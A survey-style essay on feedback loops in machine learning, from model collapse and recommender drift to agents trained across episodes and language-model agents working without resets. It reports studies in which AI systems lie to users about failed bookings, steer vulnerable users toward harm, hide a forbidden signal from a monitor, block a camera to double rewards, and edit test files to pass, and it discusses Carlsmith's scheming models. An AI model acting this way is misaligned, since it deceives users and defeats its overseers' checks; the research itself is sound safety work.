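Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that indiscriminate training on model-generated content causes "irreversible defects", which researchers now call *model collapse*. According to the summary in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), errors first accumulate and pull the model away from the true distribution, and later the rarest events in that distribution disappear permanently.

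Hardt's equation has no such effect because it assumes unlimited data. With λ = 1, meaning no human text, the model stays the same. With limited data, suppose a simple model reproduces the frequencies in its training set, and a phrase occurs in one sentence out of 1,000. A sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of not containing the phrase, and once the phrase is absent from one generation's sample, no later generation can produce it. The phrase's average frequency over many runs stays at 0.1% in every generation, but in a single long run it eventually vanishes with 99.9% probability.

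Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most such studies discard the old data at each generation, while real training sets tend to grow. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from models. Each trained model then generated a new collection of the same size. In one condition, this collection replaced the previous data, and the next model trained on it from scratch. In the other, the researchers added it to all the earlier data.

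Test loss rose with each generation when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. Accumulation also makes the training set larger, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control that used only synthetic data after the first generation but grew the training set at the same rate. Those models still got worse, though more slowly. The benefit of accumulation therefore depended on keeping the original data as well as on having more data.

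They derived the same pattern for linear regression. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of squared error, so after 100 generations the error is 100 times that of the first model. With accumulation, the newest batch is 1/i of the data at generation i and adds 1/i² as much error, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the original. In the control, where the dataset grows but is fully synthetic, generation i adds 1/i as much, and the total after 100 generations is about five times the original and still rising.

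Accumulation was less successful for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained face generators this way, the error kept rising slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses. They define collapse as error that grows without limit, so a bounded loss of quality doesn't count. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data still gives a worse final model than training on real data alone.

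The dispute was still open in 2026. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when the training data are all synthetic. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), evidence suggests that a small, fixed proportion of real data doesn't stop collapse, but that enough real data does. Hardt, by contrast, concludes that a relatively small amount of real data stabilizes training.

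Part of this disagreement may be about the size of the remaining error. Suppose each round of Hardt's recursion also adds an independent sampling error with variance v. The total variance then settles at v/(1 − λ²), which is 1.3v if half the text is human, 5.3v if 10% is, and about 50v if 1% is. A small share of human text keeps the error from growing forever, but the error may still settle at an unacceptable level.

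These differences would not be visible in the first model, because replacement and accumulation start from the same model and the same original data. Their outcomes diverge because of what the developers do with the data afterward.

### Recommenders and the people who stay

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated the retraining loop in recommenders, with 100 users and ten new items per time step. They compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and with an ideal one that was given how much each user would enjoy every item. They averaged the results over ten simulated worlds.

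In one version, the recommenders trained once, after 50 steps, and then ran for another 50. In the other, they trained at every step from the tenth onward, using all the data so far. The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and measured their overlap as the number of items both had chosen divided by the number either had chosen. They compared this overlap with its value under ideal recommendations, since people with similar tastes should make some of the same choices.

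When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one pushed the overlap above that level, and it kept growing without a matching gain in users' enjoyment of their choices. Users who got less enjoyment generally had more overlap with their neighbors. Chaney and colleagues also warn that testing on recorded choices favors recommenders similar to the one in use when people made those choices.

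The simulated users strongly favor items near the top of the list. Each user picks the item with the highest product of expected enjoyment and n^(−0.8), where n is the item's position. A user will choose the tenth item over the first only if they expect to enjoy it more than six times as much. Users can already predict their enjoyment almost perfectly, so their poor choices come mainly from favoring items near the top. Their tastes never change, and every user consumes one item per step and never leaves.

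*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a recommendation system that users can leave. New users arrive at a constant rate, and each existing user leaves at the end of a period with probability (1 − q)(1 − e), where q is the quality of the recommendations and e is the user's loyalty, which the platform can't observe. The platform can distinguish only a well-served group (q = 0.75) from a poorly served one (q = 0.25). Each group contains loyal users (e = 0.75) and restless ones (e = 0.25). In Ma's simulation, the four types arrive in equal numbers.

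A developer then tries an algorithm that raises quality for the poorly served group to about 0.44 and lowers it for the well-served group to about 0.70.

| Type of user | Chance of leaving per period, old and new | Average stay in periods, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| Well served, loyal | 6.3%, 7.4% | 16.0, 13.5 |
| Well served, restless | 18.8%, 22.3% | 5.3, 4.5 |
| Poorly served, loyal | 18.8%, 14.1% | 5.3, 7.1 |
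| Poorly served, restless | 56.3%, 42.2% | 1.8, 2.4 |

In a one-period A/B test, the new algorithm raises average quality from 0.625 to 0.637 and lowers the share of users who leave from 14.1% to 13.6%. If the platform adopts it, the number of users grows for two periods and stays above its old level until the seventh. It then settles 3.5% below the old level, and average quality settles at 0.611, lower than before the change.

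The test counts one period's departures, but a loyal user who leaves would otherwise have stayed for many more periods. In the long run, the number of users equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average stay, and the average stay is one divided by the chance of leaving in each period. Raising that chance from 6.3% to 7.4% shortens the average stay by 2.5 periods, while cutting it from 56.3% to 42.2% lengthens the stay by only 0.6. Random assignment doesn't correct for this, because both groups start with the mix of users that the old algorithm built up.

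Ma finds that the reversal occurs only if the percentage gain in quality for the poorly served group is more than nine times the percentage loss for the well-served group. In this case, it is twelve times as large (75% against 6.25%). The result also assumes that new users arrive at a steady rate that doesn't depend on quality, so it wouldn't apply to a platform with fixed membership. Ma, who works at Yelp, presents it as a theoretical possibility and gives no measurements from a real platform.

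### Lending rules that look fair at first

A rule can also meet a fairness standard exactly on the day of the decision and later harm the group it was supposed to help. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) compares three banks that lend to applicants above a credit-score threshold. The first only maximizes profit. The second must also lend to the same fraction of each group, and the third must also lend to the same fraction of those in each group who would repay.

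Liu and colleagues took the distribution of scores and the repayment rates from 301,536 American credit records from 2003. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. On average, a loan therefore raises a borrower's score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The expected gain is 30 points when that chance is 80%, but at 60% the borrower can expect to lose 15.

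If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the profit-maximizing bank lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, so its loans tend to raise scores. Requiring equal lending rates across groups led the simulated bank to lend to enough Black applicants with poor repayment prospects that the group's average score fell. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously to everyone, and the same rule did not lower the group's average score. Requiring equal lending rates only among applicants who would repay did not lower it in either case.

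The harm depends on the bank lending more than is good for some borrowers' scores once it has to equalize its lending rates across groups. It also depends on treating a refusal as harmless and measuring welfare by credit score, which leaves out what people could have done with the money. If the bank underestimates how reliably a group repays, equal lending rates are more likely to help that group. Liu and colleagues followed the scores through only one round of lending, partly because wider economic changes might outweigh the effect over longer periods.

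### What simulated users leave open

In each of these simulations, the researchers wrote the rule for how people respond. A simulation can show that a result follows from such a rule, which is enough to refute a general claim. Ma's example shows that a test can measure better quality and fewer departures even though the platform will lose users. The example can't show how often this happens, because nobody has checked whether real users leave with probability (1 − q)(1 − e).

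Running a simulation more times reduces random noise but doesn't make its assumptions more accurate. Starting from real records, as Liu and Perdomo did, doesn't either, because the records describe people before the system acted on them. The information missing from those records can determine the result. For example, the video site's predictions settle with a = 0.5 and grow without limit with a = 1.1, and data from before the first deployment isn't enough to tell which value applies.

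The basic theory of performative prediction also leaves out memory. Its distribution map depends only on the model now in use, so in the theory people respond to a recommender the same way on the first day as after a year. Real users may form habits, get bored or learn to distrust the recommendations.

To find out how people respond to a system, its operator has to change what it does and observe what follows. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that can separate a model's influence from other causes of change. The operator temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, such as "yes" for one range of cases and "no" for another, and then swaps the two. If cases of one kind become more common whenever they receive a particular prediction, the predictions are probably the cause.

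In simulated streams of 100,000 cases, the test detected feedback better with longer periods between swaps, and with short periods it often missed weak feedback. When there was no feedback, the false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20%. Gower-Winter and colleagues tried the method only on artificial data and three datasets to which they had added feedback. Using it on a live platform would mean giving some people predictions the operator knows are arbitrary. A video site might accept that for a week, but a lender probably couldn't.

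## Experiments on learners that can gain by changing later episodes

The retrained models in the previous section changed their future data as a side effect. Each round of retraining treated the latest records as fixed, so it never favored a model for having made people easier to predict. Some training methods do favor such a model, even if their designers meant them to count only immediate results. Krueger and colleagues built small tests to find out which methods do this.

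### Present, hidden, revealed, pursued

Auto-induced distributional shift is sometimes desirable. A device that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data for the better by preventing some collisions. A news recommender that drives away the readers it can't predict also changes its data. Its accuracy rises because the remaining readers are easier to predict, but its owners wanted it to get better at predicting.

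Krueger and colleagues use four terms for such cases. An incentive for a behavior is *present* if the behavior would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would adopt the behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* if it would not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

The recommender has an incentive to drive people away whenever some readers are harder to predict than others. The incentive stays hidden if training scores each recommendation only by the click that follows, because that score doesn't depend on who visits next week. Training that took later visitors into account would reveal the incentive, though the recommender might still not pursue it, perhaps because it can't work out which articles put people off. Developers who switch training methods can therefore reveal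 an incentive they didn't know about, without changing the score.

### A game against one's own past

In the reinforcement-learning test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but its own previous choice takes the place of an opponent's move.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

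Defecting always earns ½ more than cooperating on the current step. But cooperating adds 1 to the next reward, so an agent that always defects averages −½ and one that always cooperates averages 0.

The researchers set the discount factor, the weight that training gives to future rewards, to zero. The agent is supposed to care only about the present step, so it passes the test by defecting and fails by mostly cooperating. (The friendly word is misleading here. Cooperating stands for any sacrifice that makes later inputs more favorable, such as a worse recommendation today that drives away an unpredictable reader.)

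If each step counts as an episode, the previous choice is the state carried over between episodes. If a tester scores single steps and sets the previous choice by a coin flip each time, always defecting averages 0 and always cooperating averages −½. In an unbroken run, always defecting averages −½ and always cooperating averages 0.

The supervised-learning test is similar. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers drawn from bell curves centered on zero, so the best guess for each is zero. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the learner's last prediction for the second number was above 0.5, which makes the first number exactly zero. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes σ² from the next step's error. If σ² is 1, the honest predictor has an expected error of 2 per step and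 the manipulative one about 1.25.

### Which learners passed

Learners with plain training almost always passed. In the game, the agent used REINFORCE, a method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. With a discount of zero, only the same step's reward counts. That reward is higher by 1 if the agent cooperated last time, but the bonus is the same whichever action it takes now, so on average it favors neither. Cooperating now lowers that reward by ½, so the agent learns to defect. Carlsmith explains in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that such a method doesn't credit the policy that led to a favorable starting point.

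The results changed when the researchers added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At fixed intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes the learning rates. The researchers ranked the learners by their reward on the last step of each interval. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often learned to cooperate, although each still trained with a discount factor of zero and the rewards had not changed.

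With an interval of ten steps, an agent that cooperates on the ninth step enters the tenth with a bonus of 1, so the outer process is more likely to copy it. The outer process therefore rewards foresight even though the inner one doesn't.

Cooperation also appeared with an interval of one step, which this reasoning can't explain. Krueger and colleagues trace an example with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One of them switches to defecting and earns ½, so the outer process copies it over another agent. The copy also earns ½ on its first step, because the last choice in its own environment was cooperation. On that same step, the original defector earns −½ because it defected on the previous one, and the copy earns −½ a step later. The cooperators still earn 0, so they begin to replace the defectors. Selection favors cooperators here because an agent that is cooperating now probably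 also cooperated on the previous step, which raises its current reward.

Two control experiments separated these mechanisms. In the first, REINFORCE replaced the outer process and maximized the sum of rewards over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. The second used Q-learning with zero discount and no outer process. Q-learning keeps an average of the rewards that have followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average, but occasionally picks at random. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating on about 80–90% of steps.

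This happens because a random defection after a stretch of cooperation earns ½, which raises the average reward for defecting. Once defecting has the higher average, the agent defects regularly, but every defection after the first earns −½, so cooperation soon has the higher average again. In the failing runs, both averages stayed near −0.07. An agent that cooperates a fraction p of the time earns (p − 1)/2 per step, so an average of −0.07 means cooperating on 86% of steps, which fits the observed range.

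This failure needed special conditions. The researchers started the Q-learning agent with an artificial memory of a defection that earned −½, and set its previous choice to cooperation. Without this start, the agent always learned to defect. With it, the agent mostly cooperated in only 10 of 30 runs, though the behavior was still there after 50,000 steps. The experiment shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee a myopic learner, but it doesn't show that the failure is common.

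Few developers train on prisoner's dilemmas, but many select among competing versions of a system. *Scheming AIs* mentions researchers who try several learning algorithms and keep those that work best. This is also an outer process, though Carlsmith expects its effect to be much weaker than that of direct training. He warns that a training method may optimize for results further ahead than its description suggests. For instance, training a language model to predict the next word also encourages computation that helps with later words in the same text.

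### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through the copies of the environment. An agent that cooperates still gives up ½, but the next agent in that copy gets the bonus of 1. Since the outer process compares agents, cooperating now puts an agent at a disadvantage.

In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of plain training. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Once the researchers rotated the Q-learning agents, none of them cooperated most of the time.

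Context swapping failed in a more complicated simulation of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a visitor will click and recommends the one it rates most likely. Readers of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on their interest in the recommended article, and they become more interested in similar articles. The recommender can therefore change both who visits and what they like.

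With population-based training, 20 recommenders competed on accuracy every ten steps. Their accuracy rose faster than with plain training, but the mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader. Swapping did not noticeably reduce this drift, and it slowed learning when combined with plain training. The researchers think swapping is unsuited to this case because the audiences become more different from each other, so a recommender that has adapted to one audience is a poor match for the next.

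The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Below that level, population-based training produced less drift than plain training. A developer who compared the two methods on early, weak versions would therefore have wrongly concluded that population-based training was safer.

Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that a training method can increase it. The method did so only when the reader types started out about equally common and the mix of readers could change faster than their interests.

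### Recommenders that shift what people like

Training that explicitly counts future rewards directly gives a learner an incentive to change later episodes. Many platforms have adopted such training to increase long-term engagement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a simulated recommender trained this way with a myopic one that maximized only immediate engagement.

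Each simulated user's taste is a direction on a circle. Most tastes start near 130 degrees and drift toward content the users expect to see more of. Users choose less randomly when their tastes are near 80 degrees and especially near 270 degrees, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. A recommender with a long horizon can therefore gain by first moving their tastes to one of those regions.

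Standard engagement scores can't show this problem, because they measure satisfaction by users' current tastes, regardless of how those tastes have changed. The researchers added two other scores. One measures how well the chosen items match the user's original tastes. The other uses the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They also trained versions of both recommenders to maximize the sum of all three scores.

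| Score | Myopic, engagement only | Long-horizon, engagement only | Myopic, all three scores | Long-horizon, all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Appeal to original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Appeal to tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving users' tastes into one small region. There, users chose items that, on average, they would have slightly disliked at the start. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. Hiding an incentive from a learner removes its reason to cause a shift, but it may still cause one by accident.

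A long horizon was harmful only when the recommender trained for engagement alone. When it trained on all three scores, the long-horizon recommender did better than the myopic one on both measures of taste, though it had 30% less engagement than when it trained for engagement alone.

To use this method, a company would have to predict people's tastes before deployment. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on simulated histories of what users saw and chose, and used it both to train new recommenders and to score them. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the harmful one, a long-horizon recommender trained only for engagement, giving it a total of 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. The researchers also chose a setting in which manipulation would increase the learner's reward and a sufficiently capable learner would discover it, which may not be true of real platforms.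 Their simulation also represents tastes as points on a circle, which is not how real tastes are arranged.

### Language models trained on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar problem in chatbots. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Each round of training used conversations with the latest version of the chatbot.

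In one setting, the chatbot tries to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users dislike hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users describe a temptation, such as taking drugs, and some rate the chatbot higher if it encourages them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training.

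The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting susceptible. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same as before training on standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. A random sample of 150 users would have a 95% chance of including at least one susceptible person, but a benchmark with no such people would miss the behavior no matter how many questions it had.

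Two remedies had limited success. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by bringing up the weather.

These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the experiment doesn't show a model giving up approval now to get more later. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behavior did not clearly increase. They attribute this to a weak training method. The ratings also came from simulated users, although the result with 2% suggests that only a few real people would have to react this way.

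Companies have run into milder versions of the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. The company thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to make the model sycophantic. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of the chatbot changes over time.

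*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on another chatbot in public use. When the developers compared versions of the chatbot, scores from models that predicted users' approval largely matched their usual measure of quality. But they found these models unsuitable as a direct training target, because people often skip the rating when the chatbot asks a useful clarifying question and give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Two measures can agree about existing systems and still lead to different systems once developers train on them. The team used the approval models only as an extra score for ranking candidate responses.

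### Limiting how far ahead training reaches

If the danger is that an agent plans over many steps, developers can train it one step at a time and have someone else consider the long-term consequences. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose such a method in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). It aims to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want.

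Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximize

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where γ is the discount factor. MONA maximizes only

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is an overseer's judgment, made without seeing the results, of how useful the action will be later. An agent can still learn to lay groundwork for future steps, but only groundwork that the overseer recognizes as useful. It gets no credit for a trick that pays off later for reasons the overseer doesn't understand.

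The researchers compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests, which its poor programs then passed. The MONA-trained model earned less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of tests.

In the second, a model summarizes a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decides on the loan using only the summary. In the artificial data, cash flow indicates the right decision 70% of the time, while nationality indicates it every time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. The model had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than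 for a Welsh one. The MONA-trained model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

The third setting is a grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push both in and collect the reward twice. As the training horizon lengthened, the agent went from failing the task to completing it properly and then to blocking the camera. Somewhat inaccurate approval could still produce good behavior, but only with a longer horizon.

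These steps all take place within one episode. The same logic applies if each step is a whole episode and an early episode can set up a later one, but Farquhar and colleagues did not test that case. MONA also would not protect developers who trained several agents with it and kept the one with the best long-run results, because that would bring back selection by outcomes, as in population-based training.

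The method reduces performance when a good plan looks bad to the overseer. The standard example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not learn such a move. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, where developers could usually detect and fix any tricks. They intended it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

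MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as writing a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers. It fails, too, if approval depends on outcomes. In the loan setting, when the researchers based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model made the decision, the agent soon learned to signal nationality to that copy.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with a trained model as the overseer. In the original researchers' published data for the grid, agents blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs under ordinary training and in none under MONA with perfect approval, which produced the intended behavior in 99.9%. Heath's best agent with learned approval never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that seldom gets a box into the hole has little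 chance to cheat. Heath's pilot runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might have produced more success, more cheating or both.

Other researchers are lengthening the horizon on purpose. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) presents a method that trains a language agent on several attempts at a task as one unit, so that it explores in the early attempts to do better in the later ones. *MAGE* (2026) gives an agent credit for each attempt's improvement over the previous one, plus a discounted share of what later attempts earn. Before discounting, the improvements add up to the score on the final attempt, so an agent that scores 0, 0 and 1 gets as much credit for improvement as one that scores 1 every time, even though only the second agent meets the needs of a user who needs all three attempts to succeed.

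### Goals that reach beyond the episode

In the experiments above, agents learned to influence later steps because some part of the training process rewarded it. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* considers an agent that aims at later effects even though training never rewarded them, and calls such an aim a *beyond-episode goal*.

In Carlsmith's gold-coin example, a model that wants coins only for ten minutes and one that wants them over all time can earn the same reward. This can hold even if gathering coins now means fewer later, because the second model may understand that training will alter it unless it scores well. It can then gather coins now to keep its goal and pursue it later. Reward depends on behavior during the episode, so it can't favor either of two motives that produce the same behavior there. Which motive the model ends up with may depend on other factors, such as which goal is simpler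 for the network to represent.

Carlsmith gives some reasons to expect the longer goal. Goals don't usually have a time limit, so a model that learns to solve a math problem may still have that goal after its five minutes are up. A model may also measure time in words or computing steps rather than minutes, so a limit learned in training may not match the end of an episode in use. As a loose analogy, evolution never selected humans for the effects of their actions a trillion years later, yet some people care about those effects.

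However, training does not directly push a model toward such goals, and it penalizes them whenever they reduce reward. If the math model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within a century, it scores zero, and training makes that behavior less likely. Trainers can create such conflicts deliberately, for example by offering the coin-gathering model a chance to give up coins now for more coins later and penalizing it for accepting.

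An ulterior motive may also make a model worse at its work. Carlsmith compares two workers on a factory farm, an animal lover who plans to donate the wages to animal charities and someone who enjoys the job. The animal lover will probably handle the animals less efficiently, even when trying hard. If a model's values and skills are mixed in this way, an agent with a hidden long-term goal will earn somewhat less reward, and training will tend to remove the goal. But spies can work well for governments they despise, so the goal may reduce reward only slightly, and training may then leave it in place.

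Another objection is to the idea that training might turn a short-term goal into a long-term one because a model with a long-term goal would try harder to score well. Training changes a network in tiny steps and continues in a direction only if each step improves the reward, but slightly extending a model's time horizon may not improve the reward. Carlsmith finds this objection plausible but not decisive, because people have also underestimated what evolution could build in small steps, such as the eye.

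The penalty's effect therefore depends on when the goal appears. A model that doesn't yet know it is in training has no reason to hide a preference for later coins, so it will accept the trainers' offer and the penalty will work against the goal. A model that does know may refuse the offer to avoid the penalty, and it then earns the same reward as a model that cares only about the present episode.

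## Language-model agents that work through many tasks without a reset

The learners in the previous section changed their behavior during training. A language model that is no longer being trained can also act differently in its fortieth task than in its first, because it reads text left over from the earlier tasks.

### The same tasks with and without resets

Froger and colleagues measured the effect by running the same tasks from fresh starts and in unbroken sessions, with the same graders. They used two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro. In GAIA2, an agent uses a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. It has to find information in Search tasks and change something on the phone in Execution tasks. SWE-Bench Pro consists of real programming problems, called issues, from 11 software projects.

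In the unbroken sessions, an agent did up to 20 GAIA2 tasks on one phone or up to 40 SWE-Bench Pro issues from one project. The conversation and the agent's own files always carried over. On GAIA2, changes to the phone did too, so a wrongly deleted appointment stayed deleted. On SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers restored the project's code to the right version before each issue, so a bad repair couldn't break the next one, as it could when an agent maintains a real codebase.

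An agent could also fail a task simply because its correct solution to an earlier one made the later task impossible. Froger and colleagues ordered the GAIA2 tasks to prevent this, which meant excluding 65 of the 160 Execution tasks. They ran every GAIA2 task five times and every SWE-Bench Pro issue three times under each condition. The table gives average success rates.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro, fresh and unbroken | GAIA2 Search, fresh and unbroken | GAIA2 Execution, fresh and unbroken |
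|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0%, 50.2% | 87.6%, 86.2% | 83.2%, 80.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.8%, 53.6% | 90.2%, 92.1% | 70.9%, 68.2% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4%, 44.3% | 81.3%, 76.0% | 70.1%, 63.8% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro score 0.6 points apart when they start each task fresh, but almost six points apart when they work without resets. DeepSeek solved about 26 fewer of the 420 issues without resets. Its score fell by an average of 5.9 points across the three settings, although the drop on Execution alone is within the margin of error. The other two models stayed close to their fresh-start averages.

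Consistency, the share of tasks that a model solved in every run, fell more widely, dropping in eight of the nine combinations of model and setting. On GAIA2 Execution, for example, GPT-5.4 solved 89.5% of tasks at least once under both conditions, but the share it solved all five times fell from 47.4% to 33.7%. This is probably because five fresh runs of a task start from identical conditions, while in five unbroken runs the model reaches the task with five different histories. Someone who needs a task done right every time would notice this drop even if the average hardly changed.

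Froger and colleagues report that GPT-5.4's average on SWE-Bench Pro fell by only 0.2 points, while the share of issues it solved all three times fell by 7.6 points. This comparison needs caution because at least one of the reported figures must be slightly wrong. They give the average as 53.6%, but a model that solves 60.2% of issues at least once and 36.9% all three times can't average more than 52.4%.

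Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The experiment shows that models with equal scores from a fresh start can diverge over many tasks without a reset, but it doesn't show which current models would.

### Shortcuts and unchecked assumptions

All three models did less work per task in the unbroken sessions, producing 20% to 60% fewer tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). On GAIA2 the drop began with the second task, long before the context window was full, so a lack of space can't explain it.

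On SWE-Bench Pro, the models looked at 24–32% fewer files than they did from fresh starts and made their first edit sooner. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 apparently retained enough information about the project to read less without losing accuracy. DeepSeek v4 Pro cut its effort most and made broad, poorly targeted changes. It also edited existing test files to fit its changes 542 times, compared with 56 from fresh starts.

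On GAIA2, the agents wrote more small programs to process the phone's data. The contact-fetching script that stops at 130 records came from one of these sessions. It works on a phone with 120 contacts, but if a later task involves more than 130, it returns the first 130 without an error message, and the agent answers as if it had seen them all. A better script from another session stopped only when the number of contacts it had fetched matched the total the phone reported.

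Froger and colleagues found that across 1,574 task runs, agents succeeded in 77.2% of runs with scripts that assumed a fixed limit and 86.7% of runs with scripts that checked for completeness. The researchers didn't assign scripts at random or adjust for the model or the task, so part of the gap may arise because weaker models write careless scripts or because people with long contact lists generate harder tasks. An experiment could settle this by placing one script or the other in the agent's folder before otherwise identical tasks.

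The losses did not clearly grow with a task's position in the GAIA2 sequences, so they don't resemble the worst case in the compounding-error bounds described earlier. Working without a reset can also help. With the context window reduced to 32,000 tokens, Opus 4.6 solved 88.4% of Search tasks in unbroken sessions, compared with 82.8% from fresh starts.

### Why a larger context window made things worse

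With the standard window of 200,000 tokens, the software replaced older parts of the SWE-Bench Pro conversations with summaries, typically seven times per project for GPT-5.4. Summaries lose detail that a larger window might preserve. The researchers tried a window of a million tokens, which kept nearly the whole history, up to about 900,000 tokens.

Every model did worse with the larger window. Compared with fresh starts, GPT-5.4 now lost 4.3 points, Opus 4.6 lost 7.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 15.1. The models also put in even less effort. The larger window preserved more information, so lost information can't be the main cause of the decline. Language models tend to use a long text less reliably than a short one, even when it contains everything they need, and here most of the text concerned issues that the agent had already finished.

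With a window of only 32,000 tokens on GAIA2, the software also had to summarize during single tasks, and fresh-start accuracy fell by 2 to 12 points. Two of the three models produced more output in the unbroken sessions than from fresh starts, because they had to work out again what the summaries had dropped.

Adjusting the window exchanges one kind of loss for another, and the coding sessions with the standard window show both effects. DeepSeek v4 Pro produced 29% as much output as it did from a fresh start in the two tasks before each summary, and 46% as much in the two tasks after. Its behavior partly reverted once the history was gone, but its success rate did not clearly recover.

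### Training on sequences of tasks

Froger and colleagues then tried training a model for unbroken sessions, using Muse Glimmer-30B, a small model from Meta. They let the untrained version work until it had built up about 100,000 tokens of history, including many failures, and saved the session at that point. The model then practiced on the next six tasks from the saved session, over and over. The reward for task *i* was

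Rᵢ = 0.85 rᵢ + 0.15 × (average of rᵢ₊₁, …, r₆),

where rᵢ is the reward for that task alone. The last task counted only its own result.

The researchers also trained versions without the saved history, without the six-task sequences, or without either. All versions used the same 9,600 practice tasks, which resembled GAIA2 and included no programming issues. The table shows how each version did on SWE-Bench Pro.

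| Extra training | Fresh starts | Unbroken sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| Single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| Six-task sequences | 47.6% | 36.9% |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Six-task sequences after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% |

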